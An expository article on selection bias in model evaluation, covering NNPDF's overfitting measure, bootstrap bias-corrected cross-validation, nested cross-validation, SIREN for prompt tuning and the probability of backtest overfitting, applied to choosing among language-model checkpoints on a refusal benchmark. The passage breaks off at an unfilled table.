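Ball and colleagues used R_O in a dispute about the uncertainties of NNPDF4.0. In *Parton distributions need representative sampling*, Courtoy, Huston and colleagues (2022) had found curves that fit the original data at least as well as the collaboration's central result, though many lay outside its stated uncertainty. Ball and colleagues replied that these curves were overfitted. To show what overfitting looks like, they doubled the training length of their own fit, which also made the program wait longer before stopping.

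The default fit had an R_O of −0.001 ± 0.013, and the fit with doubled training had −0.027 ± 0.001. Ball and colleagues describe the second result as an overfit "at the three σ level", or three standard errors below zero. But it is 27 standard errors below zero using its own error of 0.001, and about 2 using the default fit's error of 0.013.

The error of 0.001 looks too small. With about 1,150 validation points and independent errors, the R_O of a single replica should vary by about 0.08, so reaching a standard error of 0.001 would require averaging about 6,000 replicas. *NNPDF Regression Networks* (Forte, 2023), a lecture by a member of the collaboration, also suggests a larger error. It gives −0.024 ± 0.012 for a different overfitted version, which had no limit on the size of the training steps, and repeats −0.001 ± 0.013 for the default.

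Two standard errors is therefore the safer reading. If the true value were zero, chance would produce a result that low about 2 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for three standard errors. The longer training probably caused overfitting, but R_O alone is only moderate evidence of it. As further evidence, Ball and colleagues found that the χ² on the original data fell by about 0.01 and that the gluon curve began to develop a kink in a region with almost no data to support one.

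The result for the default fit is also weaker than it looks. With an error of 0.013, a measured value of −0.001 is compatible with true values down to about −0.026, nearly as bad as the deliberate overfit. With this error, a one-sided test at the 5 percent threshold would detect a true R_O of −0.027 only about two times in three.

R_O also can't settle the original dispute directly. Courtoy and colleagues built their curves by combining existing results and comparing them with the original data, so the curves have no replica of their own and the first step of the formula can't be carried out. The argument that the curves are overfitted depends on their extra wiggles and their resemblance to the fit with doubled training, which developed a similar kink.

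### Why a validation set was not enough

Forte introduces R_O when discussing a problem that arose after the collaboration automated its choice of network settings. In *Towards a new generation of parton densities with deep learning models*, Carrazza and Cruz-Martinez (2019) used a program to search through settings such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the stopping rule, with 2,000 trials in one scan. When they chose settings by validation error alone, the resulting fits had very low χ² on both the training and the validation points, but their curves had complicated shapes typical of overfitting.

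The validation points had not revealed the overfitting because they weren't independent of the training points. Carrazza and Cruz-Martinez attribute the overfitting to correlations between points in the same data set. A random split puts some points from each data set in training and some in validation, so a network can learn a peculiarity of one experiment from the training points and score better on the validation points as a result. A refusal benchmark has the same weakness if it contains several versions of one request and a random split separates them.

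Carrazza and Cruz-Martinez responded by withholding whole data sets from both training and validation. They chose sets from seven experiments for which similar measurements remained in the fit. They then discarded settings whose error on the withheld sets was much larger than on the rest. In the example they show, the overfitted network's χ² was more than twice as high on the withheld sets as on its training data. But using the withheld sets to choose between settings made those sets validation data too. Forte asks whether such a test set is really independent, and whether it is general enough.

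NNPDF4.0 replaced the single withheld group with four groups, or folds, each containing a representative mix of experiments. The program cross-validates over these folds and chooses between the settings by their average χ² on the left-out folds. It still uses a random split within the remaining data to decide when to stop training.

Later work has kept the folds and changed what the program measures on them:

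| Work | Settings tried | Criterion on the left-out folds | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNPDF4.0 | Large automated scan | Average χ² of a single fit to the original data | The best setting |
| Cruz-Martinez and colleagues (2024) | 200 | Average χ² over 100 replicas, then the size of the uncertainties | Ten settings |
| NNPDFpol2.0 (2025) | 200 | The same two measures, with 60 replicas | One setting |
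| Cruz-Martinez and colleagues (2026) | Automated scan | A likelihood that penalizes needlessly large uncertainties | Several equivalent settings |

The third row is from *NNPDFPOL2.0* (Cruz-Martinez, Hasenack and colleagues, 2025), which fitted the distributions that describe the proton's spin. The last row refers to *Hyperoptimisation algorithm for the next generation of PDF determinations* (Cruz-Martinez, Giani and Rabemananjara, 2026). Its method is meant for the collaboration's future releases and corrects a bias in the 2024 criterion, which favored settings that increased the uncertainties.

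The 2024 and 2026 methods also reduce the risk of choosing a setting that scored best by luck. The ten settings that Cruz-Martinez and colleagues kept in 2024 all had an average χ² of 1.88 or 1.89, so if they had picked the lowest, the choice would have depended mostly on noise. They treated every setting within one standard deviation of the best as equally good on this measure. The 2026 method also combines equivalent settings, so its final uncertainty includes the effect of choosing among them. Its results broadly agree with the earlier ones, with moderately larger uncertainties where there are few data.

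None of these criteria includes R_O. Ball and colleagues used it to check finished fits and to check that overfitting didn't appear when the collaboration raised the share of training points from 50 to 75 percent. R_O would be a poor criterion for choosing settings, because a network that ignored the data and always predicted the same curve would have an average R_O of zero.

### What the replicas have in common

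The physicists make every replica by adding noise to the same original measurements. Those measurements already contain errors, which are the same in every replica, so R_O can't detect overfitting to them.

In the example with one validation point, suppose the true value is 9 and the experiment measured 10 by mistake. The networks that always predict 10 reproduce this error exactly. Their average R_O is zero because all the replicas contain the same error, so the networks do equally well on all of them.

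This matters for the choice of settings because Carrazza and Cruz-Martinez tuned on the original values, as did NNPDF4.0. If a setting was chosen because it happened to suit the errors in those values, R_O would not show it. R_O can show whether the chosen setting lets networks fit the noise in their own replicas, which is a related but different fault.

Physicists can look for the hidden part of the overfitting with a closure test, which simulates the whole experiment. They invent a set of true curves, generate artificial measurements from them, and compare the fitted curves with the invented ones. *Closure testing NNPDF3.0 with LHC observables* (2015) used such data to compare fits that stopped according to validation error with fits of a fixed length. The difference was small, which suggested that the earlier fits had little overfitting, possibly because the data set was large and repeated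 much of the same information. A team with a refusal benchmark can do this only if it can write down a realistic model of which prompts exist and how checkpoints respond to them.

### Repeating replies and judgments

The same idea suggests a test for language models. This is an inference from how R_O works, and Ball and colleagues did not test it. The prompts correspond to the original measurements, and the randomness in the replies and judgments to the added noise. The team repeats the measurement on the same 300 prompts several times and subtracts the average violation rate of the new runs from the rate that won the selection. A clearly negative result means the winning run was lucky.

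This differs from the physics in two ways. The team can observe the noise by running the checkpoint again, so it doesn't need to model it. And R_O averages over many separately trained networks, so it describes a training procedure, whereas the repeated runs describe one checkpoint and don't capture the variation between fine-tuning runs. The team should also leave the winning run out of the average, because including it shrinks the gap, by half if there is only one new run.

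How much the test can find depends on where the luck came from. For each prompt, let q be the probability that the checkpoint's reply counts as a violation. If the average of q over the source is p, then the variance of a score on n prompts, with one reply each, is

p(1 − p)/n = (variance of q between prompts)/n + (average of q(1 − q))/n.

The first term comes from luck in the choice of items, and the second comes from luck in the measurement. Scoring m replies to every prompt divides the second term by m and leaves the first unchanged.

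A typical checkpoint has a violation rate of 10 percent on each of three hypothetical benchmarks of 300 prompts. On the first, it always fails on 30 prompts and never on the others. On the second, it fails on each prompt one time in ten. On the third, it fails half the time on each of 60 prompts and never on the rest. As before, the team keeps the best of 20 equally good checkpoints with independent scores.

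| | 30 prompts always fail | Every prompt fails 1 time in 10 | 60 prompts fail half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 1.73 points | 1.73 points | 1.73 points |
| Share of the variance due to measurement | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Expected score of the winner | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Expected rate when the winner runs again | 6.9% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Prompts on which two runs of a typical checkpoint differ | 0 | 54 | 30 |

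The selection bias is 3.1 points in every column. On the first benchmark, repetition removes none of it, because the winning checkpoint fails on the same 21 or so prompts every time the team repeats the test. On the second, repetition removes all of it, and the average of enough new runs is an unbiased estimate of the true rate. On the third, repetition removes a little more than half. A single run of each checkpoint can't show which of these cases applies.

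### How much of the bias repetition can reveal

The shares in the table assume independent checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same base model share much of their luck in the choice of prompts, and shared luck adds nothing to the selection bias. Their measurement luck is separate if the replies are sampled independently. Repetition can therefore reveal a larger share of the selection bias when the candidates are similar. If all 20 checkpoints have the same q on every prompt, all of the bias comes from the measurement, even if q varies widely between prompts.

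The team can estimate this part by counting the prompts on which two runs of the same checkpoint give different results, then dividing by the number on which runs of two different checkpoints do. If the checkpoints are about equally good, this ratio is roughly the share of the expected selection bias that repetition can reveal. In the table, two independent checkpoints disagree on 54 prompts, so the ratios are 0, 1 and 30/54, or 56 percent.

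For checkpoints whose scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected bias was 1.6 points, and two checkpoints disagreed on 13 or 14 of the 300 prompts. If two runs of one checkpoint disagree on 9 prompts, repeating the benchmark should reveal about two thirds of the bias, or 1.1 points. The other half a point comes from the choice of prompts and would remain however many new runs were averaged. These estimates are rough because there are so few disagreements, and averaging over several pairs of checkpoints helps. Disagreements between runs should be counted on new runs, because selection has made the winning run unrepresentative.

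### Running the test

One new run is often too noisy to be useful. On the second benchmark in the table, it has a standard error of 1.7 points, which is more than half the bias. Averaging ten new runs reduces this to about 0.55 points. This standard error includes only measurement noise, so the interval applies to the checkpoint's average rate on these 300 prompts.

The team can also get a p-value without assuming a particular distribution. If the null hypothesis is true and the winning run was a typical run of that checkpoint, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower than all of 19 new runs. If it does, the p-value is 0.05. A team that only wants to know the size of the gap needs fewer runs.

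If the team saved the original replies, it can separate luck in the replies from luck in the judgments. Suppose the winning run had 9 violations. The judge scores the same replies ten more times and finds 12 violations on average. The checkpoint then produces new replies, and the average rises to 15. The original count was 6 below this average, 3 because of lucky judgments and 3 because of lucky replies.

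A judge can also make the same mistake consistently, such as passing every harmful reply that takes the form of a story. Repeating the measurement won't reveal this, for the same reason that R_O can't detect an error in the original measurements. Replacing the judge might reveal it, but that changes the measurement, so a different violation rate would no longer show that the winning run was lucky.

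The same applies if the judge or the software has changed since the selection. To check for this, the team should retest some of the discarded checkpoints, or all 20. If nothing has changed, the average score of all 20 should stay about the same, while the highest scores tend to fall and the lowest tend to rise. If all the scores fall by a similar amount, the team should look for a change in the setup before blaming selection.

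Even after a long adaptive search, this test requires only the selected checkpoint, its original score and the original setup, not a score matrix or a record of the search. But if the search also fitted the checkpoint to these particular prompts, the score from the second run will still include that advantage.

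## Estimating how much selection inflated the winning score

Luck in the choice of prompts can inflate the winning score, and running the winner again on the same prompts can't reveal it. To estimate this inflation, a team can repeatedly resample the prompts, pick a winner on each resample, and score that winner on the prompts left out. Tsamardinos and colleagues call their version of this method Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross-Validation (BBC-CV).

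The term "winner's curse" for this inflation comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win and overpay.

### How BBC-CV works

BBC-CV needs only the score matrix. Tsamardinos and colleagues designed it for cross-validation, where each entry comes from a model that did not train on that item, but they point out that it also works with a single held-out set. The team's 20 checkpoints and 300 prompts fit that case. The procedure has four steps:

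1. Draw rows of the matrix at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original.
2. Apply the selection rule to the drawn rows and note which candidate wins.
3. Compute that candidate's error on the rows that were never drawn.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and average the errors from step 3.

The average is the corrected estimate of the selected model's error. Subtracting the validation error from it gives the estimated selection bias. The team still keeps the candidate that won on the full matrix, and it doesn't train anything new.

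The next table shows one round with six items and three candidates, where 1 marks an error.

| Item | A | B | C | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Errors on all six items | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Errors in the resample | 2 | 1 | 3 | |

On the full matrix, A wins with a validation error of 16.7 percent. In this resample, item 3 appears twice, so A's error on it counts twice, and B wins with one error in six. B is then scored on items 2 and 6, which were not drawn. It gets item 2 wrong and item 6 right, so the error for this round is 50 percent.

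Other rounds give different values. The average over every possible resample that leaves out at least one item, with ties going to the earlier column, is 33.5 percent, and the estimated bias is about 17 points. The corrected figure is almost the same as the average error of the three candidates, 33.3 percent, because the candidates are hard to distinguish with only six items.

Step 3 uses only the left-out rows because the drawn rows were used to choose the winner. If the team scored several replies to each prompt, it should draw all the replies to a prompt together. Otherwise, some of those replies could be used to choose the winner and the rest to test it. Tsamardinos and colleagues give the same rule for repeated cross-validation. The team should also keep different versions of the same request together.

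### Why the estimate is slightly too high

One draw misses a given item with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 33.5 percent for six items and 36.7 percent for 300, and it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8 percent, as n grows. Each round therefore uses about 190 different prompts to choose a checkpoint and the other 110 to test it.

Choosing a winner in a resample is noisier than choosing one on the original data. A candidate's score on the drawn rows varies with both the original sample of 300 prompts and the resampling, and these two sources contribute about the same variance. The total variance is what the team would get by choosing on 150 prompts, so BBC-CV estimates the true error of a winner chosen with half the data.

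If the candidates are equally good, the noisier choice makes no difference, because every winner has the same true error. If they differ, a noisier choice picks a worse candidate on average, so the estimate is too high. In the earlier example of 20 checkpoints whose true violation rates vary around 10 percent, the winner on average scores 5.4 percent and has a true rate of 7.7 percent. BBC-CV would return about 8.1 percent, overestimating the bias as 2.7 points instead of 2.3, but overestimating a violation rate is safer than underestimating it.

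With real cross-validation, a second reason the estimate is too high is that the tested models trained on only part of the data, while the final model trains on all of it. This problem doesn't affect finished checkpoints.

BBC-CV can also fail in the other direction. A checkpoint with no violations wins or ties in every resample. If the selection rule breaks ties in its favor, every round returns zero and the average is zero, no matter how many checkpoints the team tried.

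### Nested cross-validation and the Tibshirani correction

Nested cross-validation is the standard way to avoid the bias. The analyst splits the data into K groups, sets one aside, and runs the whole search on the rest, including the cross-validation that picks the winner. The analyst then tests that winner on the group set aside. After repeating this process with each group set aside in turn, the analyst averages the errors to get the estimate.

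Nested cross-validation requires training many more models than BBC-CV. With K groups and C configurations, it needs K²C + K + 1 models, including those for the final choice. For ten groups and 610 configurations, that is 61,011 models, compared with 6,101 for ordinary cross-validation and the final fit. BBC-CV needs no models beyond those 6,101.

This advantage disappears when the candidates are finished checkpoints. The team can pick a checkpoint on nine tenths of its prompts, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat this for each tenth, all from the same score matrix. Since each choice uses 270 prompts, the estimate in the example would be about 7.8 percent, which is closer to the true 7.7 than the bootstrap's 8.1 is.

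Tibshirani and Tibshirani proposed a correction in 2009 that needs less computation. For each group of items, it subtracts the lowest error of any candidate from the overall winner's error on that group. It then averages these differences over the groups and adds the result to the winner's validation error.

If the six items in the example are split into the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, A has the lowest error in the first and last pairs. In the middle pair, A has an error of 50 percent and B has none. Averaged over the three pairs, the difference is 16.7 points, which gives a corrected error of 33.3 percent. With two groups of three items, no candidate beats A in either group, so the correction is zero.

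The correction cannot exceed the winner's validation error, so the corrected error lies between that error and twice that error. A winner with no errors therefore receives no correction. Tsamardinos and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which each group is a single item and at least one candidate gets each item right. The correction then doubles the winner's error, so 70 percent becomes 140 percent.

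They compared the methods on 98,000 simulated score matrices with 20 to 1,000 items and 50 to 2,000 candidates.

| Method | Models to train (K = 10, C = 610) | Average bias in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6,101 | Accuracy up to 17 points too high, less with more items |
| Tibshirani correction | 6,101 | Too optimistic with 20 or 40 items, too pessimistic with 60 or more |
| Nested cross-validation | 61,011 | Close to zero throughout |
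| BBC-CV | 6,101 | More pessimistic than nested cross-validation by 1.3 points on average and 3.4 at worst |

The gap between the last two rows is what we would expect if BBC-CV selects the winner using the equivalent of half the items and nested cross-validation selects it using nine tenths.

Tsamardinos and colleagues also sampled 20 to 500 cases from nine real data sets and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They estimated each winner's true performance on the 70 percent of the data they had set aside. The uncorrected scores were too high in samples of up to 100 cases, but their bias was close to zero in samples of 500. Nested cross-validation and BBC-CV both had low bias, although nested cross-validation overestimated performance by about 3 points in samples of 40 cases from two of the data sets. BBC-CV usually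 underestimated performance.

The result at 500 cases is little reassurance for a team with 300 prompts. A bias of two percentage points is small for an accuracy of 70 percent, but it would make a violation rate of 5 percent look like 3 percent.

In their abstract, Tsamardinos and colleagues claim that BBC-CV has smaller bias and variance than both alternatives. But in their simulations, nested cross-validation had bias closer to zero, and they don't compare the variance of the estimates. The case for BBC-CV is that it takes less computation than nested cross-validation. They suggest using the computation saved to repeat the cross-validation with different splits. With ten repeats, which take about as much computation as nested cross-validation, the search usually found better models when it had at least 40 cases.

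### Confidence intervals after selection

BBC-CV also gives a confidence interval, which is the range containing the middle 95 percent of the errors from step 3. This range tends to be wide because each round tests on only about 37 percent of the items. For a fixed candidate, the standard deviation of the errors across rounds is about 1.3 times the standard error of its full benchmark score.

On the nine real data sets, the intervals were too wide with 20 cases and closer to the right width with 100. With 500 they were no longer too wide, mainly because of two data sets on which the method was too pessimistic and the true performance was often better than any value in the interval.

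Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, compared nine methods and variants for computing confidence intervals for the winning model's performance. AutoML (automated machine learning) software tries many combinations of algorithms and settings and keeps the best. They used simulated data and 11 public data sets, with 50 or 500 training cases. They required each method's lower bound on the winner's AUC to hold at least 95 percent of the time, and rated bounds closer to the true value as better.

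BBC-CV and a faster variant performed best on both criteria. The variant resamples the cross-validation groups instead of the individual items, so with ten groups it resamples only ten rows. One baseline bootstrapped the winner alone, which ignores the selection. Three of the four researchers work for the company that sells the AutoML software used in the study, and two of them helped develop BBC-CV, so an independent comparison would be useful.

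### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues built a related method for searches over prompts. A tuner is a program that tries many instructions, worked examples and settings for a language model and returns the configuration that scored best. Their method, SIREN, starts when the tuner has finished:

1. Freeze a shortlist of the configurations that the search retained.
2. Score each of them on an evaluation pool, a set of items that the tuner never used.
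3. Split the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
4. Turn each configuration's score on the scoring part into a weight. Better scores get larger weights, and the weights add up to one.
5. Average the configurations' scores on the held-out part using these weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

The weights in step 4 come from the softmax function. A configuration with score s gets a weight proportional to e^(s/τ), where τ is called the temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the best score, and a high one spreads it evenly.

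The interval comes from a multiplier bootstrap. SIREN calculates how much each item affected the final estimate through the held-out scores and the weights. It then subtracts the average contribution from each item's contribution, multiplies each difference by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and adds up the results. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different set of items. In one timing test, the calculation took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 milliseconds for resampling the items and repeating all the splits, and the two methods gave nearly identical intervals.

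This calculation requires smooth weights. If SIREN picked only the best configuration, a small change in one item's score would usually have no effect but would occasionally change the winner, and the calculation would miss those jumps. In a simulation with two configurations of slightly different quality, intervals based on picking the best configuration contained the true value as little as 89.8 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95. With softmax weights, coverage stayed between 93.7 and 96.0 percent.

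Another simulation used 500 items and gave every configuration the same true accuracy, about 59.6 percent. The best score was 1.5 points too high with three configurations and 4.0 points too high with 50. SIREN's estimates were off by at most 0.3 points. When a system with 50 configurations was compared with an equally good system with three, the system with 50 had the higher best score 94 percent of the time.

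In a further test with 50 equally good configurations, an ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score contained the true accuracy only 49.3 percent of the time. Every interval that missed lay entirely above the true accuracy. The intervals were wide enough, but they were centered on inflated scores.

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark on academic subjects. They tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models with two tuners and four search budgets, which gave 176 combinations of subject, model, tuner and budget. For each combination, they calculated a reference value, the result that SIREN's weighting rule would give over 100,000 random splits of the same scores. On average, the best score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and the tuner, while SIREN's average error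 was at most 0.2 points. They also compared each method's verdict on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt with the reference verdict. SIREN's verdict matched in 167 of the 176 cases, and the best score's matched in 109.

### What SIREN estimates at temperature 1

The reference in these experiments uses SIREN's own weights, so the results depend on those weights. The simulations used a temperature of 0.1, but the MMLU-Pro experiments used a temperature of 1. The table shows the difference for two configurations that score 0.70 and 0.80 on both parts of the pool.

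| Temperature | Weight of the 0.70 | Weight of the 0.80 | SIREN's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.773 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.800 |

At temperature 1 the estimate is close to 0.75, the average of the two scores, even though the better configuration's true score is 0.80. When the scores are close together, the estimate is roughly their average plus their variance divided by the temperature. If a shortlist's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimate at temperature 1 is less than a tenth of a point above their average.

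SIREN's estimate is therefore the expected score from picking a configuration almost at random from the shortlist, which is not why people tune prompts. The team in the running example would weight each of its 20 checkpoints at about 5 percent and get nearly the average violation rate of all 20.

One of the MMLU-Pro results shows how far apart the two quantities can be. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget, the best prompt scored 32.4 percent. When Zhang and colleagues picked the best prompt on half of the pool and scored it on the other half, the average over ten splits was 32.3 percent, so selection had hardly inflated the score. SIREN's estimate was 21.3 percent because the other prompts on the shortlist were much worse. Since the default prompt scored 32.5 percent, SIREN's estimate would imply that tuning had lowered the score by 11 points, although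 the winning prompt was about as good as the default.

This case is extreme, but the averages show a similar pattern. Over all 176 combinations, the best score averaged 1.85 points above the reference. Prompts picked on half of the pool and scored on the other half still averaged about 1.0 point above it. Little of that second figure is inflation, because the prompts were chosen and scored on different items. More than half of the apparent optimism therefore comes from comparing the winner with a reference close to the shortlist's average. The remaining 0.8 points is a rough estimate of the inflation, perhaps slightly too high because choosing on half of the pool is less reliable than choosing on all of it.

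Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two targets differ, and in one appendix they compare each method with its own target instead of a common one. The average error is then 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both get the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. However, this comparison understates the best score's error because it simulates fresh data by redrawing items from the same table in which the winner came first, so it treats much of the winner's luck as real quality. If the configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the comparison would show only about 30 percent of the bias.

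In Appendix D.4, Zhang and colleagues report running the tuner ten times for one model on the law questions, twice on each of five development samples, and testing the results on 200 further items. In the run they had chosen beforehand, SIREN's estimate was 34.96 percent, and the same weights gave 34.73 percent on the further items. The configurations returned by the ten runs averaged 35.20 percent.

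The weighted rule scored 0.47 points lower than the returned configurations, with a 95 percent interval from −2.98 to +1.89. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interval is too wide to show that the two agree within one point, and that the experiment doesn't establish that SIREN's target is the performance of the configuration the tuner chooses.

A team that wants the error of the checkpoint it will deploy could lower the temperature. If two checkpoints' pass rates differ by two points, a temperature of 0.005 gives the better one 98 percent of the weight. But this is much like a hard pick, so the interval loses some accuracy when the leading checkpoints are close. A simpler option is to score the selected checkpoint directly on the evaluation pool, which needs no correction because the search never used those items.

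### From an estimate of bias to a test

The selection bias is positive whenever more than one candidate has a real chance of winning, so there is little point in testing whether it is zero.

A more useful null hypothesis is that the model's true violation rate is at or above the limit it has to meet. The share of BBC-CV rounds above that limit serves as an approximate p-value. Suppose the rounds for the team's search average a violation rate of 4.8 percent, and 5 percent of them return more than 7.5 percent. The team can then reject a true rate of 8 percent or more at the usual threshold of 0.05, but it can't reject a true rate of 7 percent. An ordinary one-sided interval around the winner's 3 percent has an upper bound of 4.6 percent, so a team that ignored the selection would have declared the checkpoint safely below 5 percent.

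The team can also test whether the winner is better than the other candidates. If all the candidates are equally good, the column labels within each row are arbitrary, so the team can shuffle the scores within every row, find the best column total and repeat. In the example with six items, each row has one error that could belong to any of the three candidates, which gives 3⁶ = 729 equally likely arrangements. The best candidate has at most one error in 639 of them, so the p-value is 0.88. A's single error is therefore no evidence that A is better than B or C, and its whole lead may be luck.

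The corrected estimate also predicts the violation rate on later prompts. Suppose the checkpoint violates the policy on 9 percent of 300 such prompts. This is about two standard errors above the corrected 4.8 percent, allowing for the noise in both numbers. Luck among the recorded candidates then probably doesn't fully explain the result, and the team should look for harder prompts, contamination or candidates missing from its matrix.

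### Candidates missing from the matrix

BBC-CV repeats the selection using only the columns it is given, so leaving out strong competitors makes the correction too small. If only the winner's column is left, the estimated bias is zero.

The problem is worse when the team kept the best candidates and deleted the rest, because the survivors were chosen partly for their luck on the same prompts. Suppose the team scored 100 independent checkpoints, each with a true violation rate of 10 percent, and kept the five with the lowest scores. The winner scores about 5.7 percent on average, so the true bias is about 4.3 points. The five survivors average about 6.5 percent on the benchmark, although they are no better than the deleted checkpoints. Running BBC-CV on these five columns gives a corrected rate of about 8 percent, which removes roughly half of the bias. The team cannot detect the other half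 from the remaining matrix.

An adaptive search has the same effect even if the team saves everything, because the later columns already contain luck from the same prompts.

SIREN avoids this problem by using a separate evaluation pool. Neither a short shortlist nor a long, adaptive search biases the estimate, because no configuration was selected based on its scores on the pool. This holds only until the team uses the pool scores to continue the search.

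## Checking whether the winner still ranks well on other items

BBC-CV estimates how far the winning checkpoint's score is from its true performance. A team may also want to know whether choosing by score gave it a better checkpoint than a random pick would have. It can test this by choosing the top-scoring checkpoint on half of its prompts and checking that checkpoint's rank on the other half.

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) presents such a check for trading strategies. Investors test a strategy with a backtest, a simulation of how it would have performed on past prices. A computer can run millions of backtests on the same price history, so the best result may be mostly luck. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the probability that the strategy that performs best on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest.

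### How to calculate PBO

PBO needs a score matrix. In finance, each row is a period such as a day, each column is a strategy, and the entries are profits and losses. The procedure has six steps:

1. Cut the rows into an even number S of equal blocks, keeping the rows in time order.
2. List every way of choosing half of the blocks.
3. For each choice, score all N candidates on the chosen half and note which one does best.
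4. Rank the candidates on the other half, from 1 for the worst to N for the best, and find the rank r of the candidate from step 3.
5. Compute the relative rank ω = r/(N + 1) and its logit, λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)).
6. Count the splits in which λ is zero or negative. Their share is the PBO.

The logit is zero when the winner ranks at the median, positive when it ranks above and negative when it ranks below. Taking the logit doesn't change the PBO, but a plot of the logits shows how much the winner's rank varies between splits.

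Suppose the team has four checkpoints and cuts its 300 prompts into four blocks of 75. The table shows the violations in each block.

| Checkpoint | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Violations of A, B, C, D on the other blocks | Winner's rank r | ω | λ |
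|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 5, 4, 8, 6 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.41 |
| 1 and 3 | A | 6, 4, 9, 7 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.41 |
| 2 and 3 | A | 6, 3, 7, 10 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.41 |
| 1 and 4 | B | 3, 8, 7, 5 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 2 and 4 | B | 3, 7, 5, 8 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 3 and 4 | B | 4, 7, 6, 9 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

Three of the six logits are negative, so the PBO is 50 percent. B has no violations in block 4, so it wins whenever the team uses that block to choose, and it then ranks below the median on the remaining prompts.

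Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks for most purposes, which gives 12,870 splits (misprinted in their paper as 12,780). With four years of daily data, each block covers a quarter of a year, so patterns within a quarter stay intact. The two halves of each split are the same size, so their scores are about equally reliable.

They calculate that with so many splits the standard deviation of the estimated PBO is below half a percentage point. This calculation assumes the splits are independent, but they all reuse the same data. Suppose there are only two candidates. The one that wins on one half loses on the other whenever chance differences between the halves outweigh its overall lead. With many blocks, the PBO is therefore roughly the two-sided p-value for the difference between the two candidates' total scores. If the candidates are equally good, the PBO is about as likely to be 5 percent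 as 50 or 95, and using more splits doesn't reduce this variation.

### What a high or low PBO means

If all the candidates are equally good and their results on different items are independent, the winner on one half of the items is equally likely to have any rank on the other half, so the PBO is 50 percent on average. The average is slightly higher for a small odd number of candidates, because the middle rank has a logit of zero and counts as a failure. With nine candidates, for example, it is 5/9, or 56 percent.

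The next table gives approximate values for four hypothetical searches with 300 prompts and independent errors.

| True violation rates of the checkpoints | PBO | Winner's score is too low by | Winner's true rate, compared with the average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at 10% | 50% | 3.1 points | The same |
| 20 at 10% and 20 at 50% | 0% | 3.1 points | 20 points better |
| 20 varying around 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.73 points | 25% | 2.3 points | 2.3 points better |
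| One at 2% and 19 at 10% | Under 1% | Almost 0 | 7.6 points better |

When all 20 checkpoints have a true rate of 10 percent, the PBO is 50 percent, even though choosing any of them does no harm. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a group of equally skillful strategies has a high PBO because none is clearly better than the rest.

Adding 20 hopeless checkpoints brings the PBO down to zero, because the winner is always one of the original 20 and so always ranks in the top half. But its score is just as inflated as before, and the choice among the original 20 is still pure luck. For this reason, Bailey and colleagues warn against including candidates that are bound to fail.

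A checkpoint with a true rate of 2 percent beats 19 checkpoints at 10 percent on almost any set of prompts, so the PBO is close to zero. The winning checkpoint's score is also nearly unbiased in this example. If the team had already tuned that checkpoint on the same prompts, its score could be inflated while the PBO stayed low, because the advantage would appear in both halves of the split. PBO therefore measures how well the selection rule works on a particular group of candidates, and BBC-CV is better for estimating the error in the score.

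Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a selection when its PBO exceeds 5 percent. That threshold seems too strict for choosing between checkpoints. In the search where true rates vary around 10 percent, the PBO is about 25 percent, but choosing by score still lowers the true violation rate by 2.3 points on average. If the team must use one of its checkpoints, rejecting the best-scoring one would make the outcome worse.

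The PBO also depends on which candidates the team saved. Discarding some can raise it, although Bailey and colleagues say that hiding trials makes overfitting look less likely. In the earlier example, the team scored 100 equally good checkpoints and kept only the best five. Because the five have nearly the same total score, one that does unusually well on one half of the prompts must do unusually badly on the other half. Their PBO will therefore be well above 50 percent on average, compared with 50 percent for the full set.

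### Tests on artificial data

Bailey and colleagues measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. They generated random returns for 99 worthless strategies and one exceptional strategy, then rescaled each series so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was exactly 0 for the worthless strategies and an annual 0, 1 or 2 for the exceptional one. The last column of the table is a rough calculation for 100 strategies and 1,000 days without the rescaling.

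| Sharpe ratio of the exceptional strategy | 100 strategies, 1,000 days | 200 strategies, 1,000 days | 100 strategies, 2,000 days | Without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
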